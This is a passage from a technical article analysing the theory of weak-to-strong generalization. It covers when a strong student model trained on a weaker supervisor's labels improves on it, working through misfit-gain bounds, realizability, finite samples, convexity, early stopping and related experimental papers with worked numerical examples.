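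The result also depends heavily on the condition on the mean weights. Because their squares have a bounded sum while d grows, the average supervisor's predictions shrink to zero on nearly every input. The supervisor's error therefore approaches the average squared value of the target plus B, and the student's approaches the same value plus γB. If the average squared target is 1, B is 1 and γ is one half, the supervisor's error is 2 and the student's is 1.5, but a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. The student improves by following an uninformative supervisor in fewer directions. If the supervisors' average predictions did not shrink to zero, the student's default of zero would no longer match w̄ in the unseen directions, and R would not vanish.

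The example also does not show that a large student beats a small one, because it compares an extremely large student with its own supervisor. A student with no features would always answer zero and gain B, which is more than B(1 − γ). Xu and colleagues say that a larger student makes improvement easier to observe in their setting but does not necessarily maximise it.

Their language-model experiments give more indirect support. They fine-tuned whole networks from the GPT-2 and Qwen families on classification tasks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. To approximate w̄, they fine-tuned several supervisors from the same pretrained model on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. For a dataset of Amazon reviews, they used five separate sets of 10,000 examples. Students that learned from the averaged predictions had a lower test loss than students with a single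 supervisor, and the gap was smaller for larger students. The authors take this as a sign that larger students approach w̄.

However, the averaged predictions w̄ cover all the supervisors, not just those that could have produced a given student, and two students can have a similar loss without making similar predictions. The experiments also raise a problem for the explanation, because larger students mainly reduced the bias, which was much greater than the variance. A student of any size that matches w̄ should have the same bias as its supervisors, so averaging out the differences between supervisors cannot account for the reduction. Larger students also did not always do better. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter student had a lower loss than the 14-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very capable student may reduce the misfit too far.

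### Training reduces the disagreement that limits the gain

Yao and colleagues reach a similar concern by asking how large, rather than how small, the improvement can be. For classification with KL divergence, they show that the errors of student and supervisor differ by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training minimises this disagreement, so they conclude that the training objective probably constrains the improvement. In their proof, the constant depends on the smallest probability that the models may assign to any class. If that probability is 0.01, the constant is about 650, and the limit excludes very little unless the disagreement is tiny.

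Squared loss gives a much sharper limit. The square root of d is a distance, so the triangle inequality applies to t, s and w:

√E_w ≤ √E_s + √M.

The student's distance from the target is therefore at least the difference between the other two distances. Squaring gives E_s ≥ E_w − 2√(E_w · M) + M, or

G ≤ 2√(E_w · M) − M.

This limit holds for any three functions. The ceiling in the previous section depended on the student's error, whereas this one uses the weak supervisor's error, which developers can estimate if they keep back some correctly labelled examples. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the gain is also at least M:

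M ≤ G ≤ 2√(E_w · M) − M.

| Misfit as a share of the weak error | Smallest possible gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 19% |
| 4% | 4% | 36% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

To halve the supervisor's error, a student must have a misfit of at least 8.6 per cent of that error. To remove nine tenths of it, the misfit must be at least 47 per cent. Students with unrestricted linear heads are always at the lower end of the range of gains. A student reaches the upper end if it lies on the straight line between the supervisor and the target. This was the case in the earlier example with the supervisor at 1.1e1, where the gain of 0.21 was the maximum.

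The conflict between the training objective and the gain is less direct than Yao and colleagues suggest. If V is fixed and the student finds the best fit over the whole distribution, the misfit is the squared distance from w to V, and more training cannot reduce it. The misfit does fall if V grows, as in the nested-class argument. Stopping training early to increase the misfit does not guarantee improvement, because the student may move away from the target.

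Yao and colleagues' experiments show that longer training can reduce a student's accuracy when it adjusts the whole network. The task was to pick the less harmful of two replies. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones, and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model supervised three others. As the students were trained for more epochs (passes through the data) to imitate their supervisors more closely, their accuracy fell towards that of the supervisors. The largest GPT-2 model fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95 per cent. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the weak labels. Perfect imitation on the test examples would have given the two models equal accuracy, so the largest student must have made errors there that its supervisor did not make.

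## What happens when the student's class does not contain the target

The assumption in Theorem 1 that matters most in practice is that V contains the target t. If it does not, the student may discard correct parts of the supervisor's labels along with the errors, and can end up worse than the supervisor even though V is convex and training finds the best fit.

### Theorem 2 and its approximation term

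Charikar and colleagues relax this assumption in their Theorem 2, which also allows for a finite training sample. Let t_V be the member of V closest to t, so that ε = d(t_V, t). The theorem assumes the following.

- The set of heads is convex, and so V is too.
- The outputs of t, of w and of every function in V stay within fixed limits.
- The student ŝ is the member of V with the smallest average squared error on n inputs, which come independently from the input distribution and have the weak supervisor's outputs as labels.

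Then, for any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

d(ŝ, t) ≤ E_w − d(ŝ, w) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼).

The constant C measures how complex the class of heads is. O(√ε) is at most some constant times √ε when ε is small, and the other two terms are defined similarly for large n. Those two terms come from the finite sample and vanish as n grows, leaving the projection s and the term O(√ε).

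The proof of the approximation term applies Theorem 1 to t_V instead of t. Since t_V is in V,

d(w, t_V) ≥ d(s, t_V) + M.

This compares both models with the wrong function, so the proof has to replace t_V with t on each side. Two triangle inequalities do the job:

√E_s ≤ √d(s, t_V) + √ε and √d(w, t_V) ≤ √E_w + √ε.

Squaring both and substituting them into the first inequality gives

E_s ≤ E_w − M + 2ε + 2√(ε · E_w) + 2√(ε · d(s, t_V)).

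Because the outputs are bounded, E_w and d(s, t_V) stay below a constant, so the last three terms together are at most a constant times √ε. Theorem 2 as stated does not cover the most common case, unrestricted linear heads, because their weights can make the outputs arbitrarily large.

### A shorter route to a sharper bound

A tighter bound, which needs no limits on the outputs, follows from the gain identity. Charikar and colleagues do not state it, so what follows is a derivation and not a quotation of their result. Start from G = M + 2E[(w − s)(s − t)] and insert t_V between s and t:

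G = M + 2E[(w − s)(s − t_V)] − 2E[(w − s)(t − t_V)].

The middle term is at least zero. This is the argument from the proof of Theorem 1, which works for any member of V and so works for t_V. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last term to 2√(M · ε). Therefore

G ≥ M − 2√(M · ε).

The bound guarantees an improvement only when the misfit M is more than four times the approximation error ε. Because of the square root, even a small ε weakens the guarantee considerably. If ε is 1 per cent of M, the bound guarantees a gain of 80 per cent of M. At 4 per cent it guarantees 60 per cent, and at 25 per cent it guarantees no gain.

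This bound is never weaker than the one from the chain of triangle inequalities. The student fits the weak labels at least as well as t_V does, so √M is at most √d(w, t_V), which is at most √E_w + √ε. Multiplying by 2√ε shows that the correction here, 2√(M · ε), is no larger than the sum of the first two of the chain's three corrections. Xu and colleagues also don't assume realizability, but their correction depends on the average supervisor w̄ instead of on ε.

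### Linear heads: what the student cannot express

For unrestricted linear heads, w − s is orthogonal to V. The middle term of the identity is then zero, and the gain has an exact formula:

G = M − 2E[(w − s)(t − t_V)].

The function w − s is the part of the weak supervisor that the student cannot express, and t − t_V is the part of the target that the student cannot express. The gain is less than the misfit when these two functions tend to have the same sign, meaning the supervisor captures some of the part of the target that the student cannot express.

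Adding and subtracting ε turns the formula into a comparison of two errors:

G = E[((w − s) − (t − t_V))²] − ε.

The student's component outside V is always zero, and its error there is ε. The weak supervisor's component outside V is w − s, and its error there is the first term on the right. Inside V the two models make the same error, so the student improves on its supervisor exactly when the supervisor's error outside V is greater than ε.

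The earlier example with orthonormal functions e1, e2 and e3 shows the range of outcomes. V contains the combinations of e1 and e2, the weak supervisor is 1.5e1 + e2 + e3, and the student is 1.5e1 + e2. The misfit is 1 for any target. If the target is 2e1 + e2 + c·e3, then ε is c².

| c | ε | E_w | E_s | Misfit | Gain | Bound M − 2√(M · ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
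| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With c = 0 the target is in V, the supervisor's e3 term is entirely error, and Theorem 1 applies. With c = 1 the e3 term is correct, so dropping it raises the student's error by as much as it lowered it at c = 0. At c = 0.5 the supervisor's coefficient is too high by the same amount that the student's is too low, so their errors are equal. At c = −0.5 the supervisor's coefficient has the wrong sign. The student reduces the error on e3 from 1.5 to 0.5, and the gain is twice the misfit. When the target can lie outside V, the same misfit can therefore occur with gains ranging from well below zero to well above the misfit.

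The bound is exact in the first three rows, where the gain is 2c = 2√ε less than the misfit. No proof could therefore replace √ε in Theorem 2 with a term that shrinks faster. The shorter derivation also gives a tighter bound here. At c = 0.5 it gives the true gain of 0, while the chain of triangle inequalities allows a gain as low as −0.71.

However, a large ε does not always reduce the gain. Suppose the target is 2e1 + e2 + 5e4, where e4 is a further orthonormal function that neither model uses. Then ε is 25, and the bound does not guarantee any gain. But the missing term adds 25 to both models' errors, so the gain is still 1, equal to the misfit. With linear heads, realizability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the gain to equal the misfit. The gain falls below the misfit only when the supervisor captures part of the target that the student's class cannot represent.

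At the other extreme, all of the misfit may be lost knowledge. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, bound the student's error without assuming realizability or convexity. Their setting is reward models, which score the responses of a language model, and they average over responses that the weak model generates. In the notation used here, their bound is

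E_s ≤ (√E_w + √M)².

Here the misfit adds to the student's possible error instead of reducing it. A projection onto a convex class can reach this limit. If the target is 2e1 + e2 + 2e3 and the supervisor is 2e1 + e2 + e3, the supervisor has half the correct coefficient on e3. Its error and the misfit are both 1. The student drops e3 and has an error of 4.

The table also shows when extra features help, which the earlier comparison of nested classes could not. A student with e3 as an extra feature would copy the supervisor completely, so its gain would be zero in every row. The smaller student's gain is negative whenever c is above 0.5, so the extra feature helps in those rows.

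### Supervisors learn from true labels

In the table c could be anything, but in practice the supervisor's contribution outside V is likely to be at least partly right, because the supervisor learned from true labels. Suppose the supervisor has e3 as a separate feature. With enough true labels, its weight on e3 will settle at the correct value, c. If the two models' features differ only in e3, the gain is −c², so the student cannot outperform the supervisor. The student can improve only if the supervisor made mistakes outside V, either because it had too few labels or because its features mix the truth with something irrelevant.

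*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example of such mixing. The target y is normally distributed with variance 1. The supervisor's one useful feature is √η · y + √(1 − η) · ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1 and η is between 0 and 1. The student's features include y itself. The supervisor cannot use y without also using some ζ, but the student drops the ζ. As the amount of data grows, the supervisor's error approaches 1 − η and the student's approaches (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, these errors are 0.4 and 0.16, so the gain is 0.24. The misfit is also 0.24, as Theorem 1 requires when y is in V.

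A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose the target is y + cζ and the student still has no access to ζ. With η = 0.5, the supervisor's best fit to the true labels is ((1 + c)/2)(y + ζ), and the student keeps ((1 + c)/2)y. The misfit is ((1 + c)/2)², and the gain is ((1 − c)/2)² − c².

| c | ε | E_w | E_s | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
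| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | −0.1875 |

As c grows, the misfit more than doubles while the gain turns negative. The true labels lead the supervisor to put more weight on its feature as ζ becomes more informative, so the student disagrees with the supervisor more and loses more. A developer who used the misfit to predict the improvement would expect the best student in the last row, where the student's error is two and a half times the supervisor's.

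Charikar and colleagues produced the extreme version in simulations by swapping the models' roles. In one, an eight-layer network with the better representation supervised a two-layer network. In another, they made both representations by adding random noise to the true one, and the less noisy model supervised the noisier one. In both cases the misfit roughly equalled the student's loss of accuracy relative to its supervisor, so the plots mirrored the original ones. The formula for linear heads predicts this. If the supervisor is almost exactly right, w − s is close to t − t_V, and the gain is close to M − 2M = −M.

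### Checking whether the target is in V

The student, the supervisor and the misfit are identical in all four rows of the first table, but the gain varies from −1 to 2. A developer cannot distinguish these rows using only the two models and unlabelled inputs. The theorem's most attractive use is to certify an improvement from the misfit alone, but this requires an assumption that the developer cannot test with the same data.

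A partial test needs only the weak error, which a developer can estimate from a few correctly labelled examples that the supervisor did not train on. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1 the misfit cannot exceed the weak error, so a misfit above it proves that an assumption has failed. Either t is outside V or the student is not the best fit. If the student is the best fit, the two numbers also give a minimum for the approximation error:

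ε ≥ (√M − √E_w)², whenever M exceeds E_w.

In the first table, the test detects the problem at c = 1, where it gives a lower bound on ε of 0.25 (the true value is 1), and at c = 0.5, where the bound is about 0.09 (the true value is 0.25). It misses the problem at c = −0.5, where the target is also outside V but the gain is larger than the misfit.

A misfit below the weak error does not show that the student's class contains the target or that the student improved. Suppose the target is still the one from the row c = 1, and the supervisor is 0.5e1 + e2 + e3, which gives e1 far too little weight. The weak error is 2.25 and the misfit is 1, so the test detects no problem. But the student's error is 3.25, and the gain is −1. The student copies the supervisor's large mistake on e1, which raises the weak error above the misfit, so the test misses the loss of e3. Random noise in the true labels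 has a similar effect because it inflates the measured weak error.

In some of Charikar and colleagues' own results, the weak error minus the misfit is negative, which means the student's gain must be smaller than the misfit. They calculated this difference for supervisors of eight sizes on three datasets of molecular properties, averaging over three splits of each dataset. The average was negative for four of the eight supervisors on ESOL, with a lowest value of −0.89, and for one on FreeSolv. They conclude that the error terms in Theorem 2 are not negligible in these cases. The evidence is noisy, with only two of the five negative averages more than one standard deviation below zero, and it is unclear whether the cause is the approximation error or the finite sample. On the third dataset, Lipop, every average was positive, but the average gain still fell short of the misfit for all eight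 students, by between 0.04 and 0.17.

A direct check has to use true labels. A developer can train the student's head on them and measure the error on fresh examples. Xue and colleagues call the result the strong ceiling model. They show that, with light regularisation and well-behaved features, the student's error is approximately the ceiling model's error plus the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. For the exact best fits this is Pythagoras' theorem again:

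E_s = ε + d(s, t_V).

The student's error is at least ε, however good the weak labels are, so the student cannot improve on a supervisor whose error is already at or below ε. The measured ceiling error tends to overestimate ε when the true labels are few or noisy. A value near zero is therefore good evidence of realizability, but a larger one is harder to interpret because it could reflect the labels rather than a large ε.

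Estimating how well the best linear head would do takes fewer labels than finding that head, which takes roughly as many labels as there are features. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) shows that, with d features, on the order of √d labels are enough to estimate the share of the label's variance that the best linear function explains. With 10,000 features, that is on the order of 100 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The simplest version of the result requires features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The extension to other features assumes that the part of the label the linear function doesn't explain is independent noise, but here that part, t − t_V, is a fixed function of the input.

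Anyone with such labels could also compute the gain without the theorem, by measuring the weak error and the student error and subtracting the second from the first. Checking realizability is useful mainly when people can label some inputs correctly and want to rely on the misfit for others that they cannot label, such as harder questions. They would have to assume that if the student can represent the target on the easy inputs, it can also represent it on the hard ones, and Theorem 1 does not support that assumption.

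### Is the approximation error small in practice?

Defenders of the theorem argue that pretraining makes ε small. Charikar and colleagues suggest that a strong model could learn a good enough representation from abundant pretraining data, and that the approximation term goes to zero as the model becomes stronger and more expressive. Yao and colleagues made the same case for language models. Xue and colleagues add that weak-to-strong training is meant for systems that surpass people, and that such a system could plausibly get perfect results if it had true labels, which would make the ceiling error almost zero.

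These are reasons to expect a small ε in some future system, but the measurements on present models are less favourable. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained linear classifiers on frozen language and image models and found that the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. When they trained the strong models on true labels, the test loss was still substantial, and they name the failure of realizability as one significant reason for the discrepancy. The misfit tracked the gain more closely when they measured errors against the best strong model instead of the true labels. Their training objective was difficult to minimise, so poor optimisation may account for part of the gap. But linear heads trained on correct labels also had modest accuracy in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, which suggests that realizability fails there too.

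Xue and colleagues also object that the 2024 analysis assumes the strong model has a high-quality representation and leaves out the weak model's representation. The formula for linear heads supports this objection, since two students with the same ε can have very different gains, depending on whether their supervisors' features cover what the students lack. A small supervisor pretrained on a subset of the student's data may have few features that the student lacks, and then ε hardly matters. A human supervisor who understands a task's purpose in a way the model's features do not capture would be a much worse case.

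No fixed value of ε counts as small, because the bound compares ε with the misfit. As w approaches t, the student approaches t_V and the misfit shrinks towards ε, well below the 4ε that the bound requires. If ε = 0.1, a student can improve a lot on a supervisor whose error is 2, but no student in V can do better than a supervisor whose error is 0.1.

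## Whether training finds the projection

Theorem 1 assumes the student is the projection s, the member of V that best fits the weak supervisor over the whole distribution of inputs. A real student learns from a finite number of weak labels, its class may not be convex, and its training may stop before it reaches the best fit. Let ŝ be the student that training produces, and let M̂ = d(ŝ, w) be its misfit. The excess misfit is Δ = M̂ − M, where M is still the misfit of s. It is never negative, because no member of V fits the supervisor better than s.

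### What a finite sample costs

Theorem 2 contains two terms that shrink as the number of weak labels n grows, both with the exponent 1/4. Charikar and colleagues derive them in three steps.

The student minimises its average squared error on the sample, whereas the misfit is an average over the whole distribution. If all outputs stay within fixed limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ these two averages differ by at most some τ for every function in V at once, where τ is of the order √(C/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n). This property is called uniform convergence. It has to cover the whole class because the sample determines which function training picks. The constant C reflects how well functions in V can match random plus and minus signs attached to the inputs. Since ŝ fits the sample at least as well as s does,

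M̂ ≤ (sample error of ŝ) + τ ≤ (sample error of s) + τ ≤ M + 2τ.

The excess misfit Δ is therefore at most 2τ.

Applied to ŝ, the projection inequality gives d(w, ŝ) ≥ d(s, ŝ) + M, so d(s, ŝ) is at most the excess misfit Δ. A student that fits the supervisor almost as well as the projection does must therefore be close to the projection.

Finally, the triangle inequality gives √E_ŝ ≤ √E_s + √Δ, where E_ŝ is the error of the trained student. Squaring this gives

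E_ŝ ≤ E_s + Δ + 2√(E_s · Δ).

Because Δ is of the order n^(−1/2), the last term is of the order n^(−1/4), which is larger than Δ for large n. A developer needs sixteen times as many labels to halve the last term.

When the target is in V, Theorem 1 gives E_s ≤ E_w − M, so

√E_ŝ ≤ √(E_w − M) + √Δ.

This version holds whatever the reason the student fell short of the best fit, including training that stopped early. Xu and colleagues objected that later versions of the inequality give no formula for the effect of a shortfall, but this version gives one for squared loss and a convex class. A developer can also estimate Δ from the gap between the misfit on fresh inputs and the training loss. For the best fit on the sample, this gap is on average at least as large as Δ, because its training loss is no higher than the projection's, which averages M over samples.

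Suppose, for example, that V contains only constant functions, and the target is one of them. The weak labels are 0.5 too high on average and have variance 1, so E_w is 1.25. The projection is 0.5 too high everywhere, so its error is 0.25, and the misfit and the gain are both 1. A student trained on 100 labels predicts their average, which typically differs from the projection by about 0.1. If it is 0.1 above the projection, its error is 0.36, which equals the limit in the formula for Δ = 0.01. If it is 0.1 below, its error is 0.16. Over many samples, the error averages 0.26.

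In this example Δ shrinks like 1/n, much faster than uniform convergence guarantees, so the exponent 1/4 is pessimistic. Sampling error also raises the misfit and lowers the gain. The average misfit is 1.01 and the average gain is 0.99, so the misfit slightly overstates the improvement, and a developer who judged students by misfit would favor poor training.

The requirement of bounded outputs excludes heads with unlimited weights. It also excludes heads with limited weights when the features are normally distributed, because the features, and therefore the outputs, can be arbitrarily large. With unlimited weights, uniform convergence fails. Multiplying a head's weights by ten multiplies the average square of its output by a hundred, both on the sample and on the distribution, so the difference between the two averages also grows a hundredfold, and no single τ can bound it for every head.

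Theorem 2 does not formally cover Charikar and colleagues' simulations, because they use linear heads on networks with normally distributed inputs. This is a weakness of the proof technique more than of the conclusion, because ordinary least squares comes close to the best fit once labels far outnumber features, and the simulations used 2,000 weak labels to fit 16 weights.

### When the class is not convex

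Suppose V contains only two functions, e1 and −e1, where the square of e1 averages 1. The target is −e1 and the weak supervisor is 0.1e1. The supervisor's squared distance is 0.9² = 0.81 from e1 and 1.1² = 1.21 from −e1, so the student picks e1. The student's error is 2² = 4, and the weak error is 1.21. The gain is therefore 1.21 − 4 = −2.79, which is less than the misfit of 0.81.

In this example the target is in V and the student is the exact best fit, so the only condition that fails is the convexity of V. If V contained every multiple of e1 with a coefficient between −1 and 1, the student would copy 0.1e1 and do no worse than its supervisor. The proof of Theorem 1 needs convexity because it moves the student a small step towards the target, and a class of two functions has no members in between.

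If the student's class contains the target, a best-fitting student has at most four times the supervisor's error, whatever the shape of the class. Such a student fits the weak labels at least as well as the target does, so the misfit M cannot exceed the weak error E_w. The triangle inequality then gives √E_s ≤ √E_w + √M ≤ 2√E_w.

Linear heads on fixed features form a convex class, with or without a limit on their weights, but adding a nonlinear function after the head usually destroys convexity. A ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. The average of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is |x|/2, which is not the ReLU of any linear function. Fine-tuning the whole network also loses convexity, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally requires a network with more neurons. Allowing any number of neurons would restore convexity, but the student could then copy almost any supervisor.

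Convexity is sufficient for the inequality but not necessary. Charikar and colleagues repeated one of their simulations with a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the linear head. A two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one on 100 tasks, and the gain tracked the misfit closely for all three functions. Charikar and colleagues suggest that Theorem 1 may hold in more general settings.

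A short calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a reason why it might. Suppose the student's output changes smoothly with its parameters. At the best fit, no small change of parameters reduces the misfit to first order, so w − s is orthogonal to every direction in which the student can begin to move. Extend these directions in straight lines from s, and let ρ be the squared distance from the target to the nearest function they reach. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

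G ≥ M − 2√(M · ρ).

If V is almost flat between the student and the target, ρ is small and the gain can fall only slightly short of the misfit. In the example with two functions, the student cannot move, so ρ is its whole error of 4. The bound is then 0.81 − 3.6 = −2.79, which equals the actual gain. The calculation assumes only that training has levelled off, so it also applies to students in a local minimum, although ρ may be large there.

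The simulation is weak evidence about how often ρ is small in practice. All 100 tasks used the same two pretrained networks, and Charikar and colleagues used the same random seed in all their synthetic experiments. The target came from the same kind of head as the student's, on a representation with only 16 features. The supervisor learned each task from 2,000 correct labels, so it was unlikely to start on the wrong side of the target, as it does in the two-function example. The simulation also kept the student's representation fixed.

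It is unclear whether fine-tuning a whole network behaves similarly. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cite work showing that large pretrained models often change so little during fine-tuning that they behave like linear models on fixed features. The class would then be nearly flat. But they point out that Burns and colleagues obtained substantially larger gains from updating the features than from training only a linear head. A theorem about fixed features cannot explain that difference.

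### A student that has too few labels to copy

If training reaches the exact fit, a student with the same features and the same kind of head as its supervisor copies the supervisor and gains nothing. Zeinalpour and Najafi, in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that such a student can still improve on its supervisor.

In their main setting, both models are linear functions of the same p normally distributed coordinates. The supervisor learns from n correct labels with added noise, where n is less than p. Many sets of weights fit these labels perfectly, and the supervisor takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. It then labels m fresh inputs, and the student fits those labels by the same rule. Both models train to convergence without a ridge penalty.

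If m is at least p, the labels determine every weight and the student copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weight vector that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its inputs, and sets the rest to zero. High-variance coordinates have more influence on the labels, so the student keeps more of the supervisor's weights on them. On average, the shares it keeps across all p directions add up to m.

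The student therefore shrinks some parts of the supervisor more than others, which helps if it mostly shrinks errors. For example, let the target be 2e1 and the supervisor 2e1 + e2, with both e1 and e2 available to the student. For simplicity, suppose having too few labels only scales the two coefficients.

| Student | Misfit | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit: 2e1 + e2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
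| Keeps 90% of e1 and 30% of e2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Keeps 30% of e1 and 90% of e2 | 1.97 | 2.77 | −1.77 |

If the p coordinates have equal variances, the student retains the same share of each. Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that it therefore cannot improve on the supervisor, which is true unless the labels are very noisy. With 400 coordinates and 200 labels for the supervisor, the noise variance would have to be about half the target's variance for the student to improve.

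Their main results therefore assume that the variances decline as a power of the coordinate's rank. In simulations with 400 coordinates, 200 labels for the supervisor and variances that fall as rank to the power −1.8, the student was worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 weak labels and better with more, until at 400 it became a copy of the supervisor. With a steeper decline and noisier labels, the student was better than its supervisor with one or two weak labels, worse with roughly 3 to 29, and better again with more. These results are averages over random targets with the same typical weight on every coordinate, so most of the target's variation comes from the high-variance coordinates, which the student retains best. For a target that depends mainly on the low-variance coordinates, the last row of the table would be a better guide.

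Theorem 2 treats all of this as sampling error. The projection is w itself, so M is zero and the excess misfit Δ equals M̂. The formula for E_ŝ allows an error of up to (√E_w + √M̂)², which is 2.99 for the student in the second row of the table, whose actual error is 0.13. The formula must cover the worst case because it uses only the student's distance from the projection, not the direction.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish among the student's perfect fits to the weak labels. When m is less than p, infinitely many heads match all the weak labels. The improvement comes from choosing the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent does automatically in linear regression if the weights start at zero. Estimating Δ from the training loss doesn't help here either, because the training loss is zero and the estimate equals M̂.

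Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with its own set of random features. Their formulas imply that the student can improve on the supervisor only if it has more features than the supervisor. With fewer labels than student features, the number of labels must also fall within a limited range, as before. With more labels than student features, the student can improve only if it has enough features, and once the number of labels passes a threshold, more labels only help. In that case the student cannot fully represent the supervisor however many labels it has, so its gain survives at the exact fit, and sampling error only reduces that gain.

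### Stopping before the copy is complete

Early stopping can have a similar effect to a shortage of labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only a linear head. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and the best possible head for them. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts from zero, and learns from the supervisor's outputs over the whole distribution, so it has no shortage of labels.

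The inputs lie on a sphere, and the target is a spherical harmonic, a wave-like function whose degree measures how fast it oscillates. The student learns low degrees first. The supervisor's errors are mostly in degrees higher than the target's, close to the limit of what its neurons can represent. If training stops after the student has learned the target's degree but before it reaches those higher degrees, it learns the target but few of the errors.

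When the average square of the target is 1, stopping training at the best time gives the student an error of the order of the supervisor's error squared. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than this. For a supervisor error of 0.01, ignoring constants, training passes through the following stages.

| Stage of training | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
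| Start, with an output of zero | 1 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Best time to stop | 0.0001 | between 0.0081 and 0.0121 | 0.0099 |
| Full convergence | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The misfit at the start follows from the supervisor having the best head for its features, and the range in the second row follows from the triangle inequality. At the best stopping time the gain is close to the misfit, as Theorem 1 would suggest, but the theorem predicts that both are zero for this student. Any student whose error is far below its supervisor's has a gain close to its misfit, whatever produced the improvement. The misfit also doesn't show when to stop training, because it falls throughout while the gain rises and then falls.

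The right time to stop training depends on the target. If the target combines degree two with a small part of degree four, the student takes so long to learn the small part that it also picks up some of the supervisor's errors. In one such example, the best student's error is of the order of the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. If the supervisor's neurons can't represent part of the target, early stopping reduces the error by at most a constant factor. All these results assume that the random features behave like normally distributed ones. Simulations with up to 28 input dimensions agree closely with the formulas.

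*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) finds a similar pattern. With abundant data, a nonlinear student corrects labels early in training and can get worse if training continues.

A ridge penalty on the student can also prevent a complete copy. The simplest version shrinks the whole supervisor by a factor 1 − κ, and the gain is then

G = 2κE[w(w − t)] − κ²E[w²].

For small κ this is positive only if E[w(w − t)] is positive, that is, if the supervisor's outputs are too large. This can't happen when the supervisor has the best head for its features, because scaling down its outputs would give a better head. Moniri and Hassani prove a matching result for ridge regression when the coordinates have equal variance. The supervisor's best penalty is the noise variance times the ratio of coordinates to labels. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, no student penalty makes the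 student better than the supervisor. If it is below and the student has more labels than coordinates, any sufficiently small student penalty gives an improvement. If the student has fewer labels than coordinates, its penalty must be in an intermediate range, and under some conditions no penalty works.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, reach a related conclusion about how fast the error falls as the data grows. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. If the supervisor is badly tuned, the student can sometimes reach the best possible rate, even when the supervisor's own error does not fall towards zero. These gains partly make up for bad tuning that a developer could have fixed in the supervisor. They matter more when the supervisor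 is a person or a finished model that nobody can retrain.

### Nuisance or source of improvement

For a student with an unrestricted linear head and a target in V, the two readings of incomplete training describe different parts of the same gain:

G = M + (E_s − E_ŝ).

M is the improvement at the exact fit. It is never negative and is the same for every target in V. The difference E_s − E_ŝ comes from stopping short of the exact fit. It can be positive or negative, and it goes to zero with more labels and longer training.

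Treating a finite sample as a nuisance is therefore right for the guarantee, which has to hold for every target. But when a student can represent almost everything its supervisor does, M is close to zero, so the guaranteed gain is small and any substantial gain has to come from E_s − E_ŝ. This was the case in Xu and colleagues' ridge example, and it may often be the case for large pretrained models.

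Experiments can distinguish the two parts of the gain by varying the number of weak labels. If most of the gain were M, it would level off as labels were added, whereas a gain from incomplete fitting would eventually shrink. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from the teacher eventually pushed the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. This suggests that incomplete fitting matters at scale, but language models train with a different loss, and a student that adjusts its whole network has no fixed V.

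A developer who wants to exploit incomplete fitting has to choose the number of labels, the penalty or the stopping time. The best choice depends on the target, so the developer cannot find it from the models and unlabelled inputs alone and also needs some correct labels.

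## What the experiments measured

Charikar and colleagues tested the inequality on simulated data, molecular properties and text. Every student kept a fixed representation and trained an unrestricted linear head with squared loss, except in the runs with a nonlinear function after the head. The main results are plots of gain against misfit, with one point for each student-supervisor pair on each task. Gain equals misfit on the diagonal. If the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, no point can lie below the diagonal, and with unrestricted linear heads every point must lie on it.

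### Simulations with a known target

Each simulated input is eight independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 500. A five-layer network with random weights turns them into 16 features, and the target for each task is a random weighted sum of those features. The supervisor's representation is a two-layer network and the student's is an eight-layer network, each producing its own 16 features.

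To pretrain the two networks, Charikar and colleagues drew ten tasks with 2,000 correctly labelled inputs each. They gave the networks the true weights for these tasks and adjusted only the features until the weighted sums matched the labels. They then drew 100 new tasks and did the following for each one.

1. They trained the supervisor's linear head on 2,000 correctly labelled inputs.
2. The supervisor labelled 2,000 fresh inputs, and the student's linear head learned from those labels.
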